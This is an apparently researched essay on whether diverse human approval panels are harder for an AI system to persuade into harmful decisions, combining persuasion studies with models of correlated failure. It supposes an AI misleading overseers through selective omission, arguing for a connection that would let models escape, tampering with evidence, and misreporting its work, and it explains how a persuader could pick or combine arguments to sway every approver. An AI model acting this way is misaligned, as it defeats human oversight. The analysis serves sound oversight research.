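# Whether choosing AI overseers with different backgrounds and thinking styles makes them harder to persuade together

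## The proposal and the assumptions behind it

A company may require several named people to agree before it begins a training run, gives a model access to a new tool or puts the model on sale. Such rules guard against one person's mistake or bad faith. They may guard less well against an AI system that argues for the decision, since the system can make its argument to everyone who has a say. One proposed remedy is to choose people who differ in expertise, culture, ideology or cognitive style (a person's habitual way of judging, for example by intuition or by analysis), in the hope that an argument that persuades one of them will fail to persuade another.

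Suppose an AI system that helps run a company's research computers recommends connecting the training cluster to the internet so that security patches arrive within hours instead of weeks. A security engineer, a research manager and a lawyer must each agree. The recommendation is harmful because the connection would also give the models in training a way to escape, but the written case for it is strong. It gives true figures on unpatched flaws, plausibly explains how a firewall would filter the traffic, and answers the objections these three people are likely to raise, but it omits one gap in the filter.

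Each person whose consent the company needs is an *approver*, and the approvers who decide on one request form a *panel*. Under a majority rule, the system has to persuade two of the three. Under a *unanimity rule*, one refusal blocks the request, so the system has to persuade them all. How much more protection this gives than a single signature depends on why the approvers say yes. If the patch figures alarm the engineer, the manager and the lawyer equally, and the engineer agrees because of them, the other two signatures follow almost automatically. A second approver helps only in cases where the first would consent and the second would not. If the same things sway every approver, there are no such cases, and a panel of thirty is as easy to persuade as one person.

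### Three links

The case for a diverse panel is a chain of three claims:

1. Differences in background produce differences in how people judge a request.
2. Differences in how people judge produce different reactions to the same argument.
3. Different reactions lower the chance that everyone on the panel consents.

Any of these assumptions could be false even if the other two are true. The engineer, the manager and the lawyer studied different subjects, but the same company hired them, perhaps for similar qualities, and they may have learned to read a risk document in the same way. If so, their different backgrounds would not lead them to judge it differently.

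They may also judge differently and still shift their opinions together. For example, before reading anything, the lawyer might be 30% in favour of the connection, the manager 50% and the engineer 60%, and the document might add ten points to each. They would then disagree as much as they did before. The second claim is about their reactions to the argument, which are identical here even though their opinions differ.

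The third claim holds only if the more varied approvers are no easier to persuade individually. Three approvers who always react alike and are persuaded one time in ten are safer than three independent approvers who are each persuaded half the time, because the independent three would all consent one time in eight. A company that selects for variety and ignores how easily each approver is persuaded could end up with a weaker panel.

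### Positions, effects and persuadability

An approver's *starting position* is how favourable they are to the request before hearing the argument. The *persuasion effect* is the change in position that the argument causes, measured against people who did not hear it. This comparison is needed because people's answers can change between two askings for reasons unrelated to the argument.

In a large recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion by asking people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Most participants then had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that was trying to raise their rating, while a control group chatted with an AI model about something neutral. Everyone then rated the policy again. The effect is how much higher the first group's final ratings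 were than the control group's, adjusted for initial ratings. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 770 Italian adults in four weekly conversations with a language model and asked them afterwards how far the conversation had changed their opinion. The dataset includes every participant's personality and trust in AI, which makes it useful for studying who reports being persuaded. But everyone talked to a model about the assigned topic, so there is no control group to show what the ratings would have been without the argument.

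*Persuadability* is how likely a person is to be moved to consent. A person may be susceptible to arguments in general, or may resist most arguments but be susceptible to a particular one. Diversity can do little about an approver who is persuaded by every argument, but it might help a good deal if approvers are susceptible to different arguments. Researchers cannot measure either kind of susceptibility from a single conversation, because they cannot observe whether the same person would have consented without hearing the argument.

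Whether an approver consents depends on both their starting position and how far they are persuaded. If consent requires a score above, say, 50, a ten-point shift is enough for someone who starts at 45 but not for someone who starts at 20. A panel can therefore look resistant to persuasion merely because one member was sceptical at the start. But initial opposition is not a reliable barrier. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of participants who initially opposed the policy supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% of initial opponents who talked to the various kinds of human persuader.

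A *common argument* is presented to every approver in the same form, like the document about the patches. A *tailored argument* is adapted to one approver or one kind of approver, such as an argument about liability for the lawyer or about lost research time for the manager. The three claims above concern common arguments. A persuader that can tailor its arguments may be able to exploit the differences between approvers.

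### Being persuaded and being misled

An approver can be right to change their mind. If a request is safe and the argument for it is sound, the panel should consent, and refusing is an error called a *false refusal*. The failure that matters here is an approver being misled by an argument into consenting to a harmful request. An argument can mislead without containing a false statement. In the example, every figure is true, and the harm lies in what the document omits.

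A diverse panel is worth having if it reduces consent to harmful requests by clearly more than it reduces consent to good ones. This standard is stricter than "harder to persuade", which a panel could meet by including someone who refuses every request. Most persuasion experiments cannot test for the stricter standard, because they use political questions on which the researchers do not treat either answer as correct. They measure how far opinions move, but not whether they move in the right direction.

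Some evidence suggests that listeners do not separate accurate claims from inaccurate ones well by themselves. In the British experiments, both kinds of claim had about the same association with persuasion. Whether listeners felt that their partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). These listeners were members of the public in a short chat. An approver with a week, a staff and access to the test results ought to do better, though how much better is unknown.

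### Approval at an AI developer

Panels of this sort already exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into three stages: research in closed-off test environments, use by the company's employees, and release to the public. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

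The training stage has the clearest unanimity rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does) should need a structured safety document to continue. These documents are modeled on the "safety cases" used in aviation and nuclear power, which argue from evidence about risk. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Once the safety case is written, another team member looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent with an independent estimate of the risk. The team that wants the run has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, who each have a veto. They include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. OpenAI said it was putting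 the guidelines into practice.

That panel's members do different jobs and answer for different things, which may well be enough to make them read a safety case differently, but they are all senior leaders of one company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, would add the board and members of the technical staff, so that people at one level of management do not hold all the vetoes. He is mostly concerned with the pressures each person faces. A junior engineer and a chief scientist may have different incentives and still find the same technical argument convincing, so spreading vetoes across ranks is a separate measure from choosing people who think differently.

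It also matters whether the overseers have a veto. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of leaders from different parts of the company recommended safeguards, and the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendations. A persuader that can convince the decision-makers does not need to convince such an advisory group, however varied its members are.

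Refusals do happen. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within what users had authorised and in how it reported back to them on its work. The second fault is a problem for any approver who has to rely on a model's account of its own actions.

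That reliance is likely to grow. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July considers a point at which AI systems do much of the research and analysis behind a risk assessment and may also be very good at deception and at obscuring evidence. At that point, it calls for developers to examine whether AI systems have manipulated the key evidence. Such manipulation would limit what any choice of approvers can achieve. If a system has tampered with a test result, the engineer, the manager and the lawyer all read the same false number, and differences in how they think will not help unless one of them checks it.

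### How persuasive AI systems are

The worry matters only if language models can argue well. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled studies that compared them directly with human persuaders. Of 112 separate records, the most recent from May 2025, seven studies qualified, with 17,422 participants and twelve estimates of the difference. On average, the models were about as persuasive as people. The pooled Hedges' g was 0.02, which is practically zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

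About 76% of the variation among the twelve estimates (the statistic I²) was more than chance would explain. This variation is between studies that used different models, topics and formats. It doesn't show that different people in the same study reacted differently to the same message, so it doesn't support diverse panels. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation with a statistical model that included the language model, the format and the subject matter. Together these accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, and conversations did better than single messages. But the statistical model had five coefficients and an intercept fitted to only twelve data points, and it also ranked the GPT-3 generation above GPT-4. Hölbling and colleagues warn of overfitting.

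The average is also out of date. Seven of the twelve estimates came from single written messages, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 2025 and 2026 models in live conversation, in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. The models were more persuasive than ordinary members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and elite competitive debaters. They beat the debaters by 4.6 points on the 100-point scale, even though the debaters had chosen the issues. Coaching the debaters on the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but when the AI was limited to human typing speed and message length, it performed about as well as the coached debaters.

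The advantage seems to come from the number of claims. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several possible reasons why more claims persuade more, but their data cannot show which is right. One that bears on the proposal is that each listener is more likely to meet a claim that he or she finds convincing. If so, a long enough argument given to everyone can achieve much of what a tailored one would. The patch document could include one point for the engineer, one for the manager and one for the lawyer, and all three could sign even if they reacted quite differently to its parts.

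Hackenburg and colleagues name the persuasion of human auditors as a risk, but they tested individual members of the public, as did nearly all the studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled. No published experiment appears to have compared how often varied and uniform panels approve the same AI-written case. The evidence is therefore indirect. Evidence on the first two claims comes from studies of which arguments persuade which people, and evidence on the third comes from studies of groups that make other kinds of decisions, such as forecasters, jurors and judges.

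## How correlation changes the chance of swaying everyone

Suppose each of two approvers has a 20% chance of consenting to a harmful request after reading the case for it. Both consent 4% of the time if their decisions are independent, and 20% of the time if they always make the same decision. The correlation of persuasion, written ρ (rho), measures where a pair falls between these two cases.

Let p be each approver's chance of consenting, averaged over all the arguments the panel might meet. Independent approvers both consent with chance p², and approvers who always agree both consent with chance p. The correlation is the share of that gap that the actual pair covers:

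ρ = (chance that both consent − p²) ÷ (p − p²)

Since p − p² equals p(1 − p), this rearranges to

chance that both consent = p² + ρp(1 − p)

*Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) gives the general formula for two voters with different chances p₁ and p₂. Their joint probability is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

When p is 0.2, a correlation of 0.1 raises the chance that both approvers consent from 4% to 5.6%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to 8.8%. If the first approver consents, the second consents with probability p + ρ(1 − p), which at ρ = 0.3 is 44% instead of 20%. A negative correlation would lower the chance of joint consent below 4%, and at −0.25, the lowest value possible for this p, the two would never both consent.

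### Three or more approvers

With three people, the correlation between pairs no longer determines how often everyone consents. If p stays at 0.2 and ρ at 0.3, any given pair consents 8.8% of the time. The third person might consent whenever a pair does, in which case all three consent 8.8% of the time. Or no more than two people might ever consent at once, in which case the chance of all three consenting is zero. Kaniovski notes that with three or more voters, infinitely many patterns typically fit the same p and ρ.

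Calculating the chance of swaying everyone requires an assumption about how arguments differ. The *beta-binomial model* gives each argument a strength t, the chance that it sways any given approver. Strengths follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For a given argument, the approvers decide independently, so all n consent with chance tⁿ, and the panel's overall risk is the average of tⁿ over arguments. The average of t is p, and ρ grows as the strengths spread out.

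The sum is easiest to do one approver at a time. Every consent is evidence that the argument is a strong one, so it raises the chance of the next. After k approvers have consented, the next consents with chance

(p(1 − ρ) + kρ) ÷ (1 − ρ + kρ)

At ρ = 0.1 the three chances are 20%, 28% and 34.5%, which multiply to 1.9%. At ρ = 0.3 they are 20%, 44% and 57%, which multiply to 5.0%. Three independent approvers would all consent 0.8% of the time. With p at 0.2 throughout, the model gives these chances that everyone consents:

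| Approvers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 1.9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.35% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 0.02% | 0.7% |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds negligible, and for two people it nearly is. For five it makes unanimous consent about eleven times as likely.

In the same model, lowering correlation can protect a panel as much as choosing people who are individually harder to persuade. For a panel of three, cutting ρ from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the chance of swaying everyone from 5.0% to 1.9%. Keeping ρ at 0.3 and halving each approver's chance of consent, from 20% to 10%, also gives 1.9%. If the search for variety brings in people who are easier to sway, the benefit disappears once the average chance of consent reaches about 31%. Variety can therefore protect a panel, but it isn't clearly the easiest way to do so.

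People who pool estimates often summarise correlation as an *effective number of judges*, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ). If n judgments each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n, the same as if the effective number of independent judgments were averaged. At ρ = 0.3, three judges are equivalent to 1.9 independent ones and thirty are equivalent to 3.1. Adding more judges never raises the effective number above 3.3.

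The effective number of approvers is the right figure for an average, but it can badly mislead for a unanimity rule. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.3, thirty approvers all consent about 0.1% of the time. In a second model, 30% of arguments get the same reaction from everybody, either consent or refusal, and approvers decide independently on the other 70%. Each approver still consents 20% of the time, each pair still has a correlation of 0.3, and the effective number is still 3.1. But all thirty now consent 6% of the time, sixty times as often, because some arguments sway everyone. A unanimity rule depends on how common those arguments are, and pairwise correlations can't show that.

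### Majorities and the jury theorem

Most of the theory of group judgment is about majorities and starts from a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a jury decides between two options by majority vote, each juror has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and the jurors vote independently. Then a jury of any odd size above one is more likely to be right than a single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, both conclusions remain controversial, and some later theorems have the opposite conclusions.

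In the running example, a majority of three independent approvers wrongly consents 10.4% of the time, against 20% for one approver. With ρ = 0.3 in the beta-binomial model that rises to 16.4%, so correlation removes more than half of what the panel gained by voting. Under a unanimity rule the figure goes from 0.8% to 5.0%. That is a much larger proportional increase, though the panel is still four times as safe as one person. (Good requests also have to get past every approver, so a unanimity rule pays for this in false refusals.)

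The economist Krishna Ladha did much of the work on how correlated votes affect the theorem. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2016) describes Ladha's 1992 result that a large enough jury voting by majority is still almost certain to be right if the average correlation between voters is small enough. The correlation must be smaller for larger juries. In 1993 he modelled jurors who vote independently given the information in front of them. Their votes are still correlated across many cases because the information is good in some and bad in others. The beta-binomial model has the same structure, with the strength of the argument in place of the quality of the information.

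In 1995 Ladha used the Pólya urn, a model the statistician Sven Berg had also used. Someone draws a coloured ball from an urn and puts it back with another of the same colour, so each draw makes its colour more likely next time. This process produces the rising chances of 20%, 28% and 34.5% above. A group in this model still does better than one person, but no group, however large, approaches certainty.

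Pivato also describes a result by Franz Dietrich and Christian List that if all voters draw on the same few unreliable sources, even a very large electorate can be no more reliable than those sources. The document about security patches is such a source, so a hundred approvers who read nothing else will know no more about the gap in the filter than three would.

Kaniovski proves two theorems about juries whose members have equal ability and equal pairwise correlations. Under one assumption about how votes are related in groups of three or more, positive correlation makes the majority vote of a competent jury less accurate and negative correlation makes it more accurate. Adding members to a positively correlated jury can also make it less accurate until it is large enough. Under another assumption, correlation has no effect on accuracy. So even for majority votes, measuring the correlation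 between pairs is not enough to determine its effect on accuracy.

### Why independently chosen people fail together

None of this explains where correlation comes from, a question software engineers worked on in the 1980s because they had the same problem with programs. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes the majority output, in the hope that different teams make different mistakes. The idea dates from 1978 and was always expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models write code cheaply.

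Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, asked what happens if the teams really are independent, so that each program is a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of those programs that fail on it. Two randomly drawn programs both fail on x with chance θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, this is

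average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the chance that the programs fail together if their failures are independent. The second is positive unless every input is equally hard, and when it is positive, independently written programs fail together more often than the first term alone would imply.

Their illustration uses two coins. Each lands tails with chance 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If one condition is chosen at random for both coins, each lands tails half the time. But both land tails with chance 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if they were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

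The same model applies to a panel if the inputs are arguments, the programs are approvers, and failing means consenting to a harmful request. Then θ(x) is the share of possible approvers whom argument x would sway, its average is p, and its variance is the term ρp(1 − p) in the formula for two approvers. In this model, correlation measures how unequal arguments are in strength. Approvers chosen at random from the whole population will be correlated even if they have never met, because some arguments convince nearly everyone. Keeping approvers apart and hiring them separately doesn't remove this correlation.

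Correlation raises the chance of joint failure most when dangerous inputs are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five inputs, one of which comes up 99% of the time and never causes a failure. The other four are rare, but 60% and 70% of programs fail on the two most common of these. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail about 0.003% of the time, but they actually both fail 0.37% of the time, about a hundred times as often. When one fails, the other also fails nearly two times in three. Approvers would be in much the same position with an AI system that nearly always makes honest, harmless recommendations but occasionally makes a very good case for a bad one.

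Correlated failures reduce the benefit of adding more versions of a program. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a plausible spread of difficulty for programs that fail twice in ten thousand runs, and asked how many a majority vote needs to get below one failure in a billion. Their model requires seventeen, whereas five would be enough if the programs failed independently. On inputs that more than half of all programs get wrong, adding versions makes the majority *more* likely to fail. Similarly, an argument that sways 60% of people wins a majority of three approvers 65% of the time and a majority of twenty-one 83% of the time. It sways all three only 22% of the time, and all twenty-one almost never. Unanimity rules have this advantage even if the approvers don't differ in any way.

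### Choosing people who differ on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee's programmers are all draws from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use deliberately different methods, so that each method has its own pattern of hard inputs. For approvers of two types, let a(x) be the share of type A whom argument x sways, and b(x) the share of type B. A mixed pair both consent with chance

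average of a × average of b + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if arguments that work well on A also work well on B. It is negative if arguments that work on one tend to fail on the other, and then the pair is safer than two independent approvers. This is the best theoretical case for a diverse panel and the only one of these results in which diversity does better than independence.

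Littlewood and colleagues thought that nobody could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They cite two measurements of the correlation between groups of programs. One was positive, and the other was negative but came from a rather contrived experiment in which researchers had planted the errors. A mixed panel can still be worthwhile without negative covariance. Because (a − b)² is never negative, the risk for a mixed pair can't exceed the average of the risks for two A's and for two B's. A company that doesn't know which type is harder to fool should therefore prefer one of each.

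If it does know, the answer can change. Suppose half the arguments are technical and half are legal, and an engineer falls for 10% of the technical ones and 30% of the legal ones. Two engineers both consent 5% of the time. A lawyer who falls for 90% of the technical arguments and 20% of the legal ones has the opposite pattern of weaknesses, as the theory recommends. Yet the engineer and the lawyer both consent 7.5% of the time, more often than two engineers do, because the lawyer is so easy to fool on technical points.

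Littlewood and colleagues report that a two-out-of-three system built from different methods can be worse than one built from a single method, even if each method fails equally often. Suppose there are three types of overseer, A, B and C, and ten equally likely arguments. One argument sways A and B, one sways A and C, one sways B and C, and seven sway nobody, so each type is swayed by two arguments in ten. Three overseers of type A who always react alike consent 20% of the time, whether the rule is majority or unanimity. A panel of A, B and C consents 30% of the time by majority and never unanimously. Having different weaknesses therefore helps if the persuader needs all three overseers, but can make the panel easier to persuade if it needs only two.

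Their review explains the reasoning behind diverse software: different working practices should produce different programs, which should then fail on different occasions. The argument for diverse panels is similar. Their main practical conclusion is that engineers must measure whether the programs fail on different occasions rather than assume it. They also considered choosing staff by expertise, and thought it impractical for most programming teams but justified for people who review requirements, whose work is much closer to an approver's.

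### Twenty-seven programs

The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986). Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen, all from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million more cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

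Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same test 1,255 times in a million tests, and on two tests eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, about 126 tests would have had two or more failures. The excess was 100.5 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

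Programmers at different universities and with different levels of experience made some of the same mistakes. All the shared faults found by then involved programs from both universities. One Virginia program failed 323 times, and a California program failed on every one of those tests. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same mistakes as other participants. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and many of these were conceptual. For instance, more than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, but forgot 180 degrees. The students also gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest, as one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

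Majority votes of three programs still failed less often than single programs, 40 times in a million compared with an average of 700. If the programs had failed independently, the votes would have failed about once in a million.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students disputed the result, arguing that more disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. They cited a UCLA study of six programs in six languages, in which testers removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of them identical. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study had never tested for independence, and that a later NASA experiment, with twenty programs from four universities and one of the critics on its team, had also rejected independence. They seem to have had the stronger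 argument on the statistical question. They also limited their claim to the problem they had studied, and never said that multiple versions were useless.

They replied that the critics had counted identical faults, but that programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, as many of these programs did. People can likewise sign the same bad request for different reasons. If the engineer signs because of the patch figures and the lawyer signs because of a paragraph on liability, their reasoning has nothing in common, but the cluster still goes online. A panel is hard to sway only if its members differ in which bad requests they sign, so interviews that reveal varied reasoning are weak evidence that it is.

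### Strong arguments, easy people and good matches

The chance that a particular argument sways a particular person is an overall average plus three adjustments. The *argument effect* is how much better or worse than average the argument does with everyone. The *person effect* is how much more or less easily than average the person gives way to arguments of every kind. The *interaction* is whatever remains, which reflects how well this argument suits this person.

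If only argument effects exist, everyone reacts identically, so it doesn't matter who is on the panel. Person effects make the choice matter, but they are a reason to pick people who are hard to persuade, and a mixed panel is then a compromise. Suppose three arguments sway type A with chances 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and type B with chances 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The first argument works best on both types. It sways both members of a panel with chance 0.25 if they are two A's, 0.15 if they are an A and a B, and 0.09 if they are two B's. A company that replaced one of its two A's with a B would lower its risk and might well credit diversity, but replacing the other A too would have lowered the risk further.

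More generally, if the same argument is the most effective for both types, the mixed pair's risk always lies between those of the two uniform pairs. The mixed pair can have a lower risk than both uniform pairs only if there is an interaction between type and argument, such that different arguments work best on each type. Studies of persuasion often report that one group moved more than another, but that finding is of little use for choosing a panel unless the ranking of the arguments also changes between the groups.

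Here is a case in which it does:

| Argument | Chance of swaying type A | Chance of swaying type B |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Z | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two types are equally persuadable, averaging one in three, and the arguments are about equally strong overall. Nearly all the variation comes from the interaction between type and argument. The figures below assume that the persuader picks an argument at random and that, given the argument, the two approvers decide independently. Two A's both consent with chance 0.153, and an A and a B with chance 0.07. The second figure is below the 0.111 that overall independence would give, so this is an example of Littlewood and Miller's negative covariance. Drawing two people at random from a pool that is half A and half B gives 0.112, roughly the same as overall independence. To do better, the company has to deliberately pick one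 of each type.

### A persuader that picks its argument

A persuader can choose its argument to win approval, whereas nobody chose the million radar tests to make the programs fail. The persuader can draft several arguments, guess how the approvers will react, learn from earlier requests and submit the most promising one. The relevant number is therefore the chance that all the approvers consent to the best available argument, which may be much higher than the average across arguments.

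Against two A's the best choice in the table is X, which wins both with chance 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Against an A and a B, X and Y each win with chance 0.06, and the best common argument is the mediocre Z, with 0.09. The mixed panel is four times as safe as the uniform one. With random arguments it was only about twice as safe, so here a persuader's freedom to choose makes diversity look better. (This depends on both approvers reading the same argument. If X could go to A and Y to B, the chance would be 0.36 again.)

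If we add a fourth argument, W, which sways both types with chance 0.5, two A's are no easier to persuade, because X is still the best argument to use on them. But the chance of swaying both members of the mixed pair rises to 0.25, nearly three times what it was. If W swayed both types with chance 0.6, the mixed pair would be no harder to persuade than the uniform one, even though the interaction in the rest of the table would be unchanged.

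A test that samples arguments at random could easily miss this. If X, Y, Z and W are pooled with 96 arguments that sway nobody, a randomly drawn argument gets past the mixed pair less than once in two hundred tries, while a persuader that knows the pool gets past it one time in four. One argument with broad appeal barely changes the average, but it can determine how well the panel actually resists persuasion.

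Knight and Leveson's programs show the same contrast in real data. Among the programs that failed at least once, there are 90 possible pairs of one from Virginia and one from California. In 36 of these pairs, both programs failed together on at least one of the million tests. A saboteur who could choose the input would defeat those pairs every time, however rare the fatal input was. The other 54 pairs never failed together in the million tests. Some pairs did cover each other's weaknesses, but both kinds of pair combined programs from universities 3,000 miles apart, so nobody could have used geography to tell which pairs would do so.

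For human approvers, much depends on whether anything like W exists, and a persuader may be able to build one. Suppose it puts X and Y into the same document, and each part works as well as it did alone. Type A consents unless both parts fail, which happens with chance 0.4 × 0.9, so the document sways A with chance 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.64 for B. The chance that both members of a pair consent is then 0.41, whether the pair is two A's, two B's or one of each. This calculation no longer holds if the part meant for the other type puts people off, so that an A who would have accepted X grows suspicious on reaching Y. A diverse panel keeps its advantage against a long document only to the extent that this happens.

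## Ideology and culture: whether groups react differently to the same argument

A mixed panel needs types of people on whom different arguments work best, and political parties are an obvious place to look for them. Researchers have often given supporters of rival parties the same message and measured how much each side changed its views. If Democrats and Republicans respond to the same arguments about taxes, members of an ideologically mixed panel seem unlikely to respond to different arguments about a firewall.

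### Persuasion in parallel

The political scientist Alexander Coppock, who has assembled much of this evidence, argues in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2021) that groups with very different views move in the same direction and by about the same amount when they receive the same information. An argument for immigration makes both opponents and supporters slightly more favourable to it, and an argument against it lowers support in both groups, so the gap between them stays about the same.

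Coppock separates a strong form of this claim from a weak one. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. He accepts that this is false, since a large enough experiment will always find some difference. The weak form is that *backlash* doesn't occur, meaning that no group moves away from the information it receives. He mostly defends a position between the two, that groups differ in how far they move but seldom by enough to matter politically. The claim covers facts and arguments intended to shift an attitude, but not *group cues*, which are messages about which groups hold which positions.

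The book is based on 23 randomised survey experiments. Some participants read an opinion piece, watch a video or see a summary of a scientific finding, then answer the same policy questions as a control group. The usual effect is around five percentage points, or a tenth of a standard deviation, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days. In his dissertation, *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable* (2016), Coppock reported a somewhat larger average of 0.21 standard deviations across 20 experiments. He looked for backlash in subgroups defined by demographics, by earlier attitudes and by combinations of the two, and found none. Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared 27 studies with their replications, using 101,745 survey responses, and also found that subgroups mostly reacted alike.

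One of the book's experiments shows how much variation the word "parallel" allows. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby asked some of 860 Americans on an online labour market to read a newspaper piece by the Republican senator Rand Paul, who wanted a flat income tax of 14.5%. Everyone then rated a flat tax from 1 to 7. Among people who had not read the piece, Republicans were more favourable than Democrats by over a point. Reading it raised Republican ratings by 1.13 points and Democratic ratings by 0.54. (A second sample, of policy professionals, also moved in the same direction in both parties.)

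The Republicans moved twice as far as the Democrats. The difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably not chance. The piece identified its author as a Republican, which may explain part of the difference. Coppock regards the two effects as qualitatively similar, and for his purpose they are, since neither group moved away from the argument's position. The experiment tested only one argument, so it can't show whether Republicans are easier to persuade in general or whether this argument happened to suit them, and only the second would be a reason to mix the parties on a panel.

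### Forty-nine advertisements

Researchers have to try many messages on the same groups to separate those two explanations. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) did this during the 2016 American presidential campaign in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. In each of 29 weeks, the polling company YouGov supplied a representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 people. Participants were randomly assigned to watch one current campaign advertisement, two of them (in most weeks), or a car insurance advertisement. They then rated the candidates and said how they would vote. The study included 59 experiments on 49 advertisements, with 34,000 participants in total.

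On average, an advertisement moved ratings of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. Democrats, Republicans and independents reacted by similar amounts, as did people inside and outside the battleground states. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. After allowing for sampling error, the estimated standard deviation of the effects was 0.07 points for ratings and two percentage points for votes. Even an unusually effective advertisement would therefore have moved ratings by only about a fifth of a point.

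Democrats' responses were a partial exception. Advertisements favouring the Democratic side moved Democrats by 0.106 points, while those favouring the Republican side moved them by −0.026, which is indistinguishable from zero. Republicans moved by 0.04 or 0.05 whichever side the advertisement favoured. To be harder to persuade together, a mixed panel needs members with opposite preferences, but only Democrats showed a preference.

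The study's estimates of spread are also more mixed than its title suggests. When Coppock and colleagues calculated a separate effect of each advertisement for each party and for battleground and other states, the standard deviation for candidate ratings rose from 0.07 to 0.15, which more than quadruples the variance. Since the parties hardly differed on average, most of the variation seems to have come from how particular advertisements suited particular groups. A test also rejected the hypothesis that all these effects were equal (P = 0.0002). For vote intentions, however, the spread was about two percentage points by either calculation, and the same test did not reject equality (P = 0.96). Democrats still showed the same preference for their own side. Its advertisements moved their vote intentions by 2.7 percentage points in the intended direction, and the other side's by −2.3, which could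 be chance. So there is a hint of interaction in both measures, though only Democrats showed a preference for their own side.

Even when effects are small, some messages persuade more than others. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) analysed 617 advertisements that 51 campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. They found small but meaningful differences in persuasiveness, which common theories of what makes an advertisement work predicted poorly. Testing helped campaigns find the better advertisements. An AI system that could test its drafts on people, or on good simulations of people, would have the same advantage when trying to persuade a panel. If an argument shifts different groups in the same direction by similar amounts, a draft that tests well on one group should also do well on the others.

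### Theories of backlash

Several well-known theories predict something different. According to *motivated reasoning*, people want to be accurate but also to reach particular conclusions. When the second motive dominates, they interpret whatever they read as support for what they already think. *Cultural cognition*, a theory associated with the legal scholar Dan Kahan, applies this idea to values. Under this theory, people defend their individualistic or communitarian values against scientific information that seems to threaten them, and may end up holding their original view more firmly.

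If backlash were common, the case for diverse panels would be very strong. An argument that pushed one approver towards consent would push an approver with opposite values away from it, so the same argument would rarely persuade both. Their reactions would have the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller hoped for in software.

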